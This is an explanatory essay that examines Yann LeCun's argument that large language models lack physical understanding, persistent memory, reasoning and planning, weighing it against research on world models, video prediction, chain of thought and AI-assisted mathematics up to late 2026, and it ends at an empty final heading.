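# Yann LeCun's claim that large language models lack physical understanding, memory, reasoning and planning

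## What LeCun claims

Yann LeCun is a French-American computer scientist who in the late 1980s built the convolutional neural network, a design still used in image recognition. He shared the 2018 Turing Award with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio for work on deep learning, and later left Meta after twelve years to start a company, AMI Labs. Since 2023 he has argued that large language models (LLMs), the systems behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, lack four capabilities that people and many animals have: understanding of the physical world, persistent memory, reasoning, and planning. He concludes that building bigger LLMs will not produce human-level AI.

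LeCun has "no question" that machines will eventually surpass humans in every domain, according to The Brown Daily Herald's *AI pioneer Yann LeCun discusses new frontiers in the field*. But he disputes that large language models are the way to get there, though the largest AI companies have staked most of their money on them.

### How an LLM works

An LLM reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. After "The cup fell off the", a model might give "table" 60 percent and "shelf" 15 percent, with tens of thousands of other tokens sharing the rest (the figures are invented). The software then draws one token at random, in proportion to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. Repeating these steps to produce text is called autoregressive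 generation. In symbols, the model computes p(next token | all tokens so far), and the probability of a whole passage is the product of these terms, one for each token.

The model gets its probabilities from training. Developers feed a neural network an enormous amount of text, have it predict each token from the ones before, and adjust its internal numbers so that the actual next token gets a higher probability. Nobody has to label the text, because it already contains the answers. This is called self-supervised learning, and LeCun championed it long before LLMs made it famous. In a March 2024 interview (Lex Fridman Podcast, episode 416, *Transcript for Yann Lecun*), he called LLMs an impressive demonstration that the method works and said that a typical training set at the time had about 10 trillion tokens.

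After this first stage, a network continues text but does not reliably answer questions, so developers train it further. LeCun and Manyika (2026) describe the main methods in *Learning Abstractions*. In one, experts write good answers and the model learns to imitate them. In another, people rate several of the model's outputs, and training shifts the model towards the ones they prefer. A computer can replace the human raters when it can check the output, as it can with a program or a mathematical proof.

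Next-token prediction depends on a finite vocabulary, which lets a computer assign a probability to every possible next token. Nobody knows how to do the same for every possible next frame of a video, and much of LeCun's technical case is based on that difference.

### The four capabilities

In the 2024 interview, LeCun named four "essential characteristics" of intelligent systems and said that LLMs have none of them, or have them only "in a very primitive way". He didn't formally define them there, but what he means by them is fairly clear from his talks and papers.

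*Understanding the physical world* means being able to predict what will happen to things, including what will happen if one acts on them. The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT* (2026) relays LeCun's example of a dropped bottle. People can tell that it will fall and perhaps splash, but they can't predict each droplet and don't need to.

*Persistent memory* is the ability to store something new and recall it much later. For example, someone who learns in spring where the neighbours keep their spare key can still find it in autumn.

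LeCun uses *reasoning* to mean working towards an answer that one cannot recall, with more effort for harder problems. A strong chess player beats a novice almost without thinking, but slows down and weighs options against an equal. LeCun uses psychologists' terms for these two modes of thinking, System 1 and System 2, and places LLMs in System 1, partly because they use a fixed amount of computation on each token.

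*Planning* is choosing a sequence of actions by predicting where it will lead. LeCun's stock example is a trip from his office in New York to Paris. He has to get to the airport and catch a plane. To get to the airport, he has to go down to the street and hail a taxi. These steps break down further, into standing up from his chair and eventually into controlling single muscles. Nobody could plan the trip muscle by muscle in advance, because nobody knows how long the taxi will take. Such a trip therefore needs *hierarchical* planning, with coarse steps chosen first and details filled in on the way.

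The four capabilities are connected. LeCun wants a "world model", a system that takes the present state of the world and an imagined action and predicts the next state. He said at Columbia University that people can reason and plan because they can foresee where a string of actions will lead (Currin, 2024, *Meta's Yann LeCun Asks How AIs will Match — and Exceed — Human-level Intelligence*). On this account, reasoning and planning both depend on physical understanding, and only memory is somewhat separate. If a system with a poor grasp of physical objects turned out to reason well, that would be evidence against the link between the two, whether or not the rest of the claim held.

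In 2024 LeCun called LLMs useful, said that a whole industry could grow around them, and expected them to make progress. He also said that an LLM could plan the trip to Paris, in as much detail as words can describe, if its training had included similar plans. He added that people learn most of their plans from others too. But he denied that an LLM could plan for situations unlike any in its training, or get from words to the movements of standing up.

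### The argument in premises

Put in order, the case runs like this:

1. Human-level intelligence requires all four capabilities.
2. LLMs lack them, or have them only in primitive form.
3. Neither more scale nor added parts will supply what is missing.
4. So human-level AI needs a different design.

LeCun supports premise 1 mostly with examples from animals. He points out that a cat has no language, yet it understands its surroundings and plans complicated actions. This is decent evidence that language is not the root of intelligence, but weaker evidence that a machine needs all four abilities. A person with profound amnesia can no longer store new events and is still plainly intelligent, so "essential" has to mean something like "needed for the full range of what people do". The premise is hard to deny on that reading, but it would still allow a system that lacks one of the four to do most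 scientific or office work.

Premise 2 is about existing systems, so it can become outdated as new ones appear. It is also vague because it sets no threshold for "primitive", so a critic and a defender can disagree about whether the same model is still primitive.

Most of the dispute is over premise 3. In the 2022 interview behind ZDNET's *Most of today's AI approaches will never lead to true intelligence*, LeCun called scaling necessary but not sufficient, and compared existing methods to a ladder built to reach the moon. In a public debate that The Decoder covered, the physicist Adam Brown took the other side, arguing that scaling current models can keep making them more capable.

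LeCun told Fridman that the vision components people attach to LLMs are "basically hacks". But he expected many systems of the next few years to be able to plan an answer before giving it, though he thought their blueprint would be "extremely different" from that of an autoregressive LLM. If a system built around an LLM gains this ability, whether it contradicts his prediction depends largely on whether one still calls it an autoregressive LLM.

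The conclusion in 4 follows if the premises hold, but it leaves open which design to use. LeCun's candidate is JEPA, the joint-embedding predictive architecture, which learns to predict an abstract summary of missing or future data and leaves out unpredictable details. The case for JEPA needs its own evidence. The conclusion is also compatible with using LLMs in the final machine, and LeCun told ZDNET that large token-predicting models may well be a component of it.

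### Three meanings of "LLM"

People on both sides use "LLM" for different things, and so does LeCun. At least three meanings are in play.

- *The text-only model*: a network that has learned from text and nothing else. LeCun had this in mind when he told Fridman that LLMs "are purely trained from text".
- *The token predictor*: any network that predicts tokens one after another, whatever the tokens stand for. LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, a set of lecture slides from the same month as the interview, notes that tokens can represent image patches or segments of speech as well as words. His objection to this wider class is that chopping video into tokens does not make its details predictable.
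- *The full system*: a token predictor that writes out a long chain of thought, uses tools such as a search engine or a code interpreter, and keeps notes that it can read again later. Anyone who hands a day's programming to an AI agent in 2026 is using one of these.

LeCun says in his conversation with Manyika that some systems have an LLM produce many candidate answers while a separate network rates them and picks the best. He accepts that this is reasoning through search, though of "a very primitive form", and says such systems are "no longer pure LLMs".

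At Brown University in April 2026, LeCun himself said that AI systems "can win international math Olympiads". Olympiad problems are new to the contestants and take hours, so a win is a counterexample to the claim that LLMs can't really reason, if that claim covers the full system. Someone who makes the claim only about pure LLMs can accept the win and still hold the claim, on the ground that the search did the reasoning. This defence works only if the winning system really did generate and compare candidates. A single long chain of thought is ordinary next-token prediction, so a win by that means would count against the narrower claim as well. Neither kind of win affects the claim that a text-only model cannot understand the physical world, because Olympiad problems don't test knowledge of how physical objects behave.

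The narrow readings are easier to defend but establish less. *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (Brown University, 2026) reports that, in the same lecture, LeCun said an industry with hundreds of billions invested is counting on LLMs to reach human-level intelligence, and called the idea "complete BS". That statement is about what companies actually build, so it requires the full-system meaning, and an argument about how little text conveys cannot support it alone.

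### How the wording has changed

LeCun set out his programme in a June 2022 position paper, "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence", which criticised most of machine learning, including LLMs. *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models* (Dawid and LeCun, 2023), a set of lecture notes on the paper, lists three challenges: learning models that predict the world, learning to reason, and learning to plan complex sequences of actions. It does not list persistent memory, although the proposed architecture includes a short-term memory. According to the notes, LLMs show at most "an illusion of reasoning". LeCun's criticism applied to LLMs in the wide sense from the start, rather than widening later when models began to take in images. In 2022 he described his opponents to ZDNET as people who would turn video as well as text into tokens and train gigantic models on both.

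By March 2024 LeCun had added memory to the list, and his claim was at its least qualified. The slides from that month list writing and coding assistance as things LLMs are good for, and "Reasoning, planning, math" and the use of tools as things they are not good for. Later that year, in the Financial Times' *Meta AI chief says large language models will not reach human intelligence*, LeCun says that LLMs cannot plan "hierarchically", a narrower claim than his earlier statement to Fridman that they "certainly can't plan".

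At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, LeCun presented his list of what LLMs lack as a specification for machines still to be built. Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* transcribes his call for systems that learn world models from sensory input, have memory, plan actions "possibly hierarchically", reason, and are safe by design. He also said there that human-level intelligence will never come from "just training on text", as quoted in Brodsky's *Tech leaders eye world models as link to smarter AI*. The original four criticisms appear again that July in Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* (2025).

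In his April 2026 lecture at Brown University, LeCun reached the same conclusion but conceded more. He granted that AI systems write code, pass the bar exam and win Olympiads, then asked where his domestic robot was. He said LLMs are "completely helpless" in the physical world. He also criticized a newer target, the AI agents that companies were by then selling, and said almost none of them can predict the outcome of their own actions. He said nobody knows how to do hierarchical planning, which includes his own side. Neither Brown University nor The Brown Daily Herald mentions memory in its account of the lecture, though the reporters may simply have left it out.

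LeCun's position has changed most on mathematics. In March 2024 he listed it among the things LLMs are not good for. In Seoul in October 2026, according to IT之家's *AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026), he counted it with programming among their strengths, explaining that both involve predictable sequences, whereas most of the real world does not. This explanation lets him avoid crediting LLMs with reasoning. But mathematical proof is about as clear a case of reasoning as there is, so "LLMs can't really reason" now has to mean something narrower, perhaps that they do not search for answers in an abstract space, as he told Manyika people do. His position on the physical world has not changed. *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练 AI 永远无法达到人类水平智能* (杨, 2026) reported at the end of November 2026 that he had repeated, almost word for word, what he said in Paris about training on text.

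## Can a model learn the physical world from text?

To argue that text cannot teach a machine about the physical world, LeCun first compares the amount of data in an LLM's training set with the amount that reaches a small child's brain through the eyes. He has drawn the same conclusion from this comparison since at least 2024, but his numbers have changed a great deal, and the newer ones support a weaker argument.

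### The data comparison

On the Lex Fridman Podcast in March 2024, LeCun estimated that a typical LLM is trained on 10¹³ tokens of about 2 bytes each, which would take a person reading eight hours a day 170,000 years to read. He said that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and estimated that the optic nerve carries 20 megabytes a second. By these figures, the child has received more than fifty times as much data through sight as the LLM has from text.

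The newer version has 20 to 30 trillion tokens of 3 bytes each and an optic nerve that carries only 2 megabytes a second. IT之家 reported these figures from an interview clip in November 2026. The clip may well be older, since LeCun was already using the lower rate in his December 2025 debate with Adam Brown, according to TeamDay's *Do LLMs Understand?*

| | March 2024 | Newer version |
|---|---|---|
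| Tokens of text | 10 trillion | 20–30 trillion |
| Bytes per token | 2 | 3 |
| Text in total | 2 × 10¹³ bytes | 6–9 × 10¹³ bytes |
| Child's waking time | 16,000 hours | 16,000 hours |
| Optic nerve, per second | 20 megabytes | 2 megabytes |
| Vision in total | 1.15 × 10¹⁵ bytes | 1.15 × 10¹⁴ bytes |
| Vision divided by text | about 58 | about 1.3–1.9 |

LeCun rounds both of the newer totals to 10¹⁴ and calls them equal. Most of the gap closed because he lowered his estimate of the eye's data rate, which cut the ratio of visual data to text by a factor of 10. The larger text total cut it by only 3 to 4.5. *Model Distillation* (Le, 2025) gives the earlier calculation: a million nerve fibres per eye, two eyes, and 10 bytes per fibre each second. The newer rate implies one byte per fibre each second. It is probably the better figure, because Kristin Koch and colleagues extrapolated from recordings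 of guinea pig retinas in 2006 to about 10 million bits a second for a human eye, or 2.5 megabytes a second for two.

In 2024 LeCun said of language that "there's just not enough information there". By newer figures, the largest models have been trained on about as much raw data as a four-year-old has taken in, so a shortage of data can't explain what they lack. From a similar amount of data, a child learns that unsupported things fall and that hidden things still exist, while an LLM, in LeCun's view, does not. He attributes this difference to the kind of data.

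That may be right, but children differ from LLMs in many other ways. They move about, touch and drop things, and start with a brain shaped by evolution. In the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain*, Marblestone, formerly of Google DeepMind's neuroscience team, credits the brain's reward functions, the signals that steer what it learns.

Children also learn language itself from far less data than LLMs do. *AI Learning Efficiency*, an essay on a Wellesley College site, calculates that a child who heard 100 words a minute for twelve hours a day, a rate it calls ludicrously high, would hear about 105 million words in four years. Twenty trillion tokens is about 190,000 times as many. An LLM has plenty of language to learn from, so much of this difference must come from the learner and not the data.

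Children born blind are also a problem for the comparison, because they get no visual information through the optic nerve and still learn that a dropped cup falls. LeCun can answer that they learn this through touch and movement, but that would mean learning it doesn't depend on the bytes that pass through the optic nerve.

### From bytes to knowledge

Fridman objected that language is already compressed, so a byte of text may hold far more information than a byte of video. LeCun agreed, but answered that compressed data is less redundant and that self-supervised learning needs redundancy. A network can predict the hidden part of a scene only if the visible part carries some information about it, and by making many such predictions it can learn the underlying structure.

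The answer is correct but incomplete, because highly redundant data can still teach almost nothing, as an hour of staring at a wall does. Text is redundant too. Claude Shannon estimated from experiments in the early 1950s that printed English carries around one bit of information per letter, compared with 4.7 bits if all letters were equally likely and independent. The success of LLMs shows that this redundancy is enough for a model to learn a lot.

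People may use only a small part of the visual stream. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) describes a survey by the neuroscientists Zheng and Meister, who found that people type, move, perceive and remember at about 10 bits a second. Their measure counts only information that changes the outcome of a task, such as which key a typist presses, but not how hard. A fast typist produces about ten characters a second, at roughly one bit each. Over 16,000 hours, 10 bits a second comes to 72 megabytes, less than a millionth of LeCun's visual total.

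This doesn't refute LeCun either, because the 10 bits describe what people do, and a child who watches a ball roll behind a sofa may learn something without doing anything. Nobody has a good measure of how much a byte of video teaches, so the comparison can't show that text is too poor a source for learning about the physical world.

LeCun's better argument is that people rarely write down what everyone already knows. Hardly anyone writes that a plate stays where someone puts it, or that pushing a table moves the things on it. He told Fridman that intelligence needs grounding in some reality, though a simulated one might do. He gave the example of imagining a water bottle turned by 90 degrees, which takes no words. But LLMs train on trillions of tokens, including repair manuals, accident reports and physics textbooks. A good enough learner might infer the unstated facts from these, and experiments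 can test whether LLMs do.

### What models learn from text

One way to test this is to look inside a trained network for a model of what its text describes. Kenneth Li and colleagues did this in 2022 with Othello-GPT, a small network trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without the rules or a picture of the board. They then trained probes, small classifiers that use the network's internal numbers to classify each square as black, white or empty. The best probes were wrong on about 2 percent of squares. When the researchers altered the internal numbers to represent a flipped piece, the network's predicted moves changed to fit the altered board, so it was using this representation to choose moves.

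In 2023 Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark found something similar in full-sized LLMs. A simple linear formula could recover the latitude and longitude of a place from a model's representation of its name. But such maps can be inaccurate. In 2024 Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained a network on directions for taxi rides in Manhattan. It nearly always gave valid routes, but the street map implied by its predictions contained impossible streets, and it did much worse when the researchers forced it to take detours.

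In October 2026 two papers compared text models with vision models directly. Both concern the Platonic representation hypothesis, the idea that networks trained on different kinds of data come to represent the world in the same way as they grow. *Shared Geometry as a Rosetta Stone* (Schnaus, Dagès and colleagues, 2026) compared images as represented by DINOv2, a vision model, with captions written for other images, as represented by the LLM Qwen3-8B. The researchers grouped each set into clusters, matched the clusters by the distances between them, and refined the match. A single rotation-like map was enough to roughly align the two sets.

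Balestriero and LeCun (2026), in *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*, reran this method with the same two models. The resulting map matched 83.4 percent of the pictures in a standard ten-category test to the right category, compared with 10 percent for guessing. So an LLM arranges concepts similarly to how a vision model arranges pictures of them. This is hard to reconcile with the view that text contains almost no information about how the world looks.

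In their own paper, dated 29 October 2026, they asked which training task produces this resemblance most efficiently. They trained a text model with 109 million parameters to give two descriptions of the same image the same representation. The descriptions share only the scene, so the model learns to keep the scene and drop the wording. An LLM learns to predict the continuation of a text from its start, which also share an author and a style. In a smaller experiment on photo captions, the scene accounted for about 80 percent of the main part of the representation in a model trained on paired descriptions, compared with 61 percent in one trained on next-token prediction.

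To measure agreement with DINOv2, they used 1,024 images with captions. For each pair, they listed the ten nearest neighbours of the image and the ten nearest neighbours of the caption, and calculated the share that appeared in both lists. Chance gives about .01. Their model scored .184, while the LLM Qwen2.5-72B, with about 660 times as many parameters, scored .154. A model trained by next-token prediction with the same encoder and texts as theirs scored .111. The paired method reached a similar score (.109) with 42 times fewer training samples.

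Balestriero and LeCun acknowledge a serious weakness in their comparison with large LLMs. An image captioner, a program that describes pictures, wrote two of the three texts for each web image, so the "text" data included knowledge from pictures. In a smaller run, the method scored .107 with the captioner's texts and .060 with only the web page's own text and a paraphrase of it. The comparison with next-token prediction on identical texts does not have this problem.

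The result supports LeCun's complaint about next-token prediction, which he and Balestriero call "a remarkably inefficient route" to such representations. But their small model had only text as input, which counts against the stronger claim that text cannot carry this kind of knowledge. The drop to .060 does suggest that ordinary human writing carries less of it than a captioner's literal descriptions do. The test also covers only which scenes resemble each other. A model could represent a falling glass as similar to a broken one and still be unable to predict where the pieces will land.

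### Predicting video

If text leaves out how things move, an obvious remedy is to train on video in the same way. LeCun rejects this too. To predict a token, an LLM gives every token v in its vocabulary a score s(v) and turns the scores into probabilities:

p(v) = exp(s(v)) / Σ exp(s(u)), summed over all tokens u.

With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the sum has 100,000 terms, which a computer can add up easily. But for even a small colour frame of 256 by 256 pixels, with 256 levels for each of three colours, the number of possible frames has over 470,000 digits. No computer can add up that many terms. A network can instead predict the single frame that minimises its average error, but that frame is a blurred average of all the possible futures. If a ball might roll left or right, the predicted frame shows two faint balls. LeCun made this point about blur in mid-2026, according to The Next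 Web.

Video generators avoid summing over every possible frame. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it step by step until a plausible frame remains. LeCun's mathematical objection is therefore weaker than it seems. His argument about wasted capacity holds up better. When a camera pans across a room, nobody can predict the paintings on the wall or the texture of the carpet, but a network trained to predict pixels uses much of its capacity on such details. He told Fridman that his group at Meta had worked on this kind of prediction for about ten years. Networks trained to reconstruct damaged images learned worse features for recognising objects than the same networks trained with labels.

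The evidence on what video generators learn about physics is mixed. In early 2025 Saman Motamed and colleagues built Physics-IQ, a set of filmed experiments with solids, fluids, light and magnets. They gave generators the start of each film and compared the continuation with the real footage. All the models did badly, and those with the most realistic pictures were not the best at physics. Later that year Google DeepMind researchers found that Veo 3, a newer generator, could solve simple mazes and model some physical effects without special training. It also did much better than its predecessor, as proponents of scaling would expect.

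Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *From Generation to Simulation*, reviewed 200 works up to June 2026 and found objects that vanish, scenes that drift out of shape and collisions that look wrong. They argue that generators learn which images tend to follow others, not the physical laws that govern them. Only 6 of the 163 systems they checked let a user query the state of objects or physical parameters while running. But they compared these systems with traditional simulators, which can guarantee that physical laws hold. A cat couldn't meet that standard either, so failing it doesn't show a lack of physical understanding. They found shortcomings in every approach, including LeCun's.

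A more direct test is adapted from studies of infants, who look longer at impossible events. In February 2025 Quentin Garrido and colleagues showed models pairs of videos, one of a possible event and one of an impossible event, such as an object vanishing behind a screen. V-JEPA, a video model of the type LeCun favors, picked the impossible one 98 percent of the time on one benchmark. A pixel-predicting model and two multimodal LLMs, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Qwen2-VL, scored close to chance. This is the best evidence for LeCun's view of physical understanding, but he and his colleagues ran the study, and both LLMs date from 2024.

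LeCun dismissed the vision components of LLMs as "hacks". He was describing systems in which developers had trained the vision component separately and then attached it. Separate training has turned out to make little difference. In *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding*, Xu (2026) trained a vision encoder from scratch together with the language model, and it did as well on questions about images as one trained in advance. But questions about still images don't test intuitive physics, and LeCun's main complaint was that these models had not learned from video.

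### Adam Brown's reply

Brown, who works on Gemini at Google, defended LLMs in the December 2025 debate. He said they understand meaning, while LeCun said they "sort of" do, according to Thoughtful Technologist's *Do LLMs Understand?* Brown compared next-token prediction to evolution, where a simple rule applied at huge scale has produced great complexity. He argued that a model can't predict text well enough without understanding what the text is about.

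He accepted that LLMs learn slowly but denied that this matters much. TeamDay gives his example of a cat, which learns to walk in a week while a human takes a year, but isn't smarter as a result. Chess programs play far more games than any grandmaster, but they end up better than all of them.

This is a good answer to the claim that learning slowly limits how much a model can eventually learn. However, it is strongest where a system can practice many times quickly. A chess program can play itself millions of times overnight, while a robot learning to handle plates must either break many of them or train in a simulator that models friction and contact accurately. Brown's other evidence, success at the Mathematical Olympiad and circuits for arithmetic inside LLMs, is about reasoning and doesn't settle whether LLMs understand the physical world. LeCun also said in the debate that LLM progress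 was saturating, but the following year's progress was evidence against that.

### Driving and clearing the table

LeCun's favourite examples illustrate Moravec's paradox, named after the roboticist Hans Moravec. The paradox is that chess and calculus are easy for computers, but things that people do without thinking are hard. LeCun told Fridman that a 17-year-old learns to drive in about 20 hours, and that a 10-year-old can clear the dinner table and fill the dishwasher at the first attempt.

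The 20 hours a teenager spends learning to drive come after years of relevant experience. By 17 a person has been awake for perhaps 90,000 hours, much of that time spent moving around and watching traffic. LeCun would agree, since he thinks machines lack this background knowledge. But a fair comparison would be with a machine that has already had its general training.

The driving example is partly out of date as a claim about what machines can do. Waymo opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020 and has since expanded to other American cities. Its cars are at Level 4 on the industry's scale, meaning they need no driver within set areas and conditions. The Next Web reports that LeCun complained in mid-2026 that there were no Level 5 cars, which could drive anywhere. He had also named Level 5 when speaking to Fridman. Waymo's cars do not reach that level. The example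 also holds as a claim about learning speed, because Waymo needed over a decade and many millions of miles.

Robotaxis are weak evidence about LLMs either way, since they also rely on detailed maps, laser sensors and purpose-built software. EMMA, a research system from 2024, is a closer test. Waymo's engineers trained Gemini to take in camera images and write the car's future path as text. It matched or beat specialised systems on standard planning tests, but these used recorded drives, so its mistakes never affected the images it received next.

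At the debate, LeCun predicted that an LLM will never clear a dinner table and load a dishwasher, according to Thoughtful Technologist. The part about clearing a table was already in doubt if "LLM" includes systems built around one. In 2024 the company Physical Intelligence presented π0, which adds a module that outputs motor commands to a model trained on images and text. Robots running it cleared dishes and rubbish from tables. Its 2025 successor, π0.5, tidied kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in its training data, and training on web images and text helped it with unfamiliar kinds of objects.

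Neither system learned to move from text. π0 needed about 10,000 hours of robot data, while the 10-year-old in LeCun's example needs one evening. Products also lag behind the research. When the company 1X began taking orders for its NEO household robot in October 2025, it planned to have human operators steer the robot remotely through chores it could not yet do alone.

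## Memory, reasoning and planning

Of the four capabilities on LeCun's list, memory depends least on understanding the physical world and is the easiest for developers to supply from outside the network.

### Weights, context and notes

A system built around an LLM can keep information in its weights, in its context window or in stored notes. The weights are the billions of internal numbers that training adjusts, and they hold general knowledge such as the capital of Peru. In an ordinary product they stay the same after release, so conversations with users don't change them. The context window is the text that the model can take into account at one time, which in some models can be a million tokens or more. Its contents directly affect the next token, but each new conversation starts with an empty window. To keep information longer, the software around the model saves notes in a file or database,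 searches them later and pastes what it finds into the context window.

LeCun told the Lex Fridman Podcast in 2024 that LLMs "don't really have persistent memory". Developers have added stored notes that a model can search, but these are only a partial answer because the network itself stays the same. A note holds only what the model put into words at the time, and a later search may miss it. Notes also do little to improve skill. The amnesiac patient Henry Molaison got better over several days at tracing a star in a mirror, though he couldn't remember having done it before. Conversely, a model with notes can look up what happened last week, but practice has not made it better at the job.

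The reply is that written notes can serve as memory. A coding agent that reads yesterday's notes can carry on where it stopped, and it would pass the neighbours' spare key test. The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued in 1998 that a notebook can be part of a person's memory if he relies on it as others rely on their brains. If they are right, it hardly matters that the agent's notes are stored outside the network.

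Changing the weights after release is harder, because training on new material tends to damage what a network learned before. In June 2025 Adam Zweiger, Jyothish Pari and colleagues at MIT had a model write its own study material about a passage and then trained it on that material. The model then answered 47 percent of questions about the passage correctly without access to the text, compared with 33.5 percent after training on the passage alone. But as it was trained on one passage after another, its scores on the earlier ones fell. Google's Titans design, from the end of 2024, includes a small memory network whose weights change as it reads. Its designers tested it on very long texts, which is a different problem from remembering a user for a year. LeCun's criticism still fits most products if persistent memory has to mean learning in the weights, but not if it means storing something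 and retrieving it months later, which they have been able to do for some time.

### The same computation for every token

LeCun's argument about reasoning is based on how LLMs use computation. To produce a token, an LLM passes its input through a fixed number of layers (he mentioned 36 and 92 as examples). The computation behind an answer is therefore roughly the computation in one pass multiplied by the number of tokens, whether the question is easy, hard or impossible to answer. In his simplest example, from July 2025 (transcribed by Digital Watch), an LLM that must answer yes or no gets one pass to work out the answer, while a person would think for longer about a harder question.

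The weak point is that the number of tokens isn't fixed in advance. Before it answers, a model can write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, until it produces a token that marks the end of the reasoning. It might spend 50 tokens on an easy question and 50,000 on a hard one. Even a yes-or-no question can get hours of computation this way.

According to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), essentially all known results show that without a chain of thought, transformers, the type of network behind LLMs, can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. Roughly, these are problems that a circuit can solve with a fixed number of layers, however long the input, if its parts can take majority votes. Such a circuit can do many operations in parallel but few in sequence. Suppose someone repeatedly swaps two cups in a row of five. Anyone with a pencil can track the order through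 a thousand swaps, but most theorists believe that no circuit of this kind can track it for arbitrarily long sequences of swaps.

In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal studied how writing out intermediate steps before answering affects what a transformer can compute. As *Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026) states their result, if a problem of size n takes t(n) steps of computation, a transformer can solve it with at most t(n) steps of chain of thought. In the cups example, the model writes down the new order after each swap, so it only has to work out one swap at a time.

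What a transformer can compute depends heavily on the length of its chain of thought. A chain that grows only with the logarithm of the input length, about 20 tokens for an input of a million, leaves a transformer within TC⁰. A chain that grows polynomially gives exactly the class P, as *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) notes. P contains the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time, the usual definition of solving them efficiently. With no limit on the chain's length, a transformer can simulate any computer program. LeCun told Fridman that the design he prefers would be Turing complete, meaning that it could do the same, so this is no advantage over an LLM with an unlimited chain of thought.

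These theorems prove that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them. In practice, models learn much of the skill through reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The model makes many attempts at a problem, a program checks each final answer, and training makes the steps of the successful attempts more likely. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek described a model that it had trained this way without any worked examples. Its score on a hard American school competition rose from 15.6 to 71 percent. Its answers also grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, without any instruction to think for longer. LeCun had said that LLMs could not devote more resources to harder problems, and this is close to doing that.

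A few months later, Yang Yue and colleagues at Tsinghua University found that when models were allowed hundreds of attempts per problem, those without this extra training solved as many problems as those with it, or more. They concluded that the training mostly made models more reliable at reasoning they could already do.

*When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) cites a meta-analysis of more than 100 papers, which found that chain of thought helps mainly with mathematics and symbolic problems and does little or nothing for common sense. This fits LeCun's remark in July 2025 that people do most of their thinking in their heads, with a mental model of the situation, and need to write it down only for mathematics, "which is a special case", or perhaps coding.

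### Mathematics in 2026

According to The Decoder, Adam Brown pointed out in his debate with LeCun that models could solve Olympiad problems that were not in their training data. A sceptic could answer that these problems resemble earlier competition problems. Open research problems are a better test because they have no known solution that could have been in the training data.

The Riemann hypothesis, which concerns how prime numbers are distributed, had been open since 1859. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof that he had found with the company's model Claude. He released it in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, gives its length as about 17 million lines in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). He ran the whole proof through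 two independently written checkers, which found no errors.

*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a letter in which Alpöge describes what he and Claude each contributed. Alpöge planned to combine two ideas that worked in a simplified setting, and he found the corresponding setting for the real problem. From there, he wrote, Claude "far outpaced" him. For example, one step needed a chain of theta lifts, which are operations that carry one kind of mathematical function into another. Claude proposed a chain whose length grows as the square root of the range of numbers under study, and Alpöge expected this to astonish other mathematicians.

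The psychologist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of LLMs, argues in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* (2026) that current AI could not have done it alone, because an exceptional mathematician guided the work for months. That seems a fair reading of this case, but it doesn't fit OpenAI's release of 377 mathematical results in October. For most of those, a person chose the problem and the system did the rest from a single prompt, according to the *Quanta Magazine* report that Torres (2026) summarises in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*.

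In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, De Toffoli and Duede object that a proof should give people insight, and that these proofs don't. This may be a good reason for mathematicians to be unhappy, but a machine can reason its way to a result even if its proof gives readers no insight.

### LeCun's answers

LeCun's general objection to this style of reasoning is that it searches among strings of text, which is wasteful because a great many strings express the same thought. He told Fridman that a system should look for an answer among abstract representations and turn it into words only at the end.

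The Riemann proof gives this some support. Five days after the announcement, Luke Sernau, working with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original. Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that Alpöge had by then admitted he let the length run on partly as a joke and expected most of it to be unnecessary. Still, waste is an objection about efficiency, and chess programs win even though they examine millions of useless positions.

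Reasoning outside words does not require giving up LLMs. In December 2024, Shibo Hao and colleagues, some of them at Meta, trained a language model to feed its internal numbers back into itself instead of writing out its reasoning steps. It did better than a model using ordinary chain of thought on a logic test that required searching among many paths, but worse on school arithmetic problems.

LeCun has also argued that mathematics and code are unusually well suited to predicting symbols. According to the Korean news site iNews24, he said in Seoul in October 2026 that current AI only reproduces knowledge people have accumulated, except in mathematics and software development. This is a large exception, because he accepts that in these two fields LLMs do more than repeat what they have read.

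LeCun responded to the Riemann proof after Elon Musk declared that superintelligence had arrived. He said it still could not learn to drive, which a 17-year-old learns in 20 hours, the Telugu newspaper Andhrajyothy (2026) reports. In *« La superintelligence est en train d’arriver »*, Imperatrice (2026) reports that he called it "une drôle de superintelligence", an odd sort of superintelligence.

This is a reasonable answer to Musk, since "superintelligence" ought to cover more than mathematics, but it does not defend the 2024 claim. LeCun listed reasoning and physical understanding as separate capabilities, and he did not limit his statement that LLMs "can't really reason" to reasoning about objects. His evidence, the fixed computation per token, applies equally to mathematics. He now appears to think that LLMs can reason where symbols capture the whole problem and a computer can check the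 result, which is a narrower and more plausible claim. It also weakens his view that reasoning grows out of a model of the physical world, because the systems he calls helpless with objects have produced new mathematics.

### How errors add up

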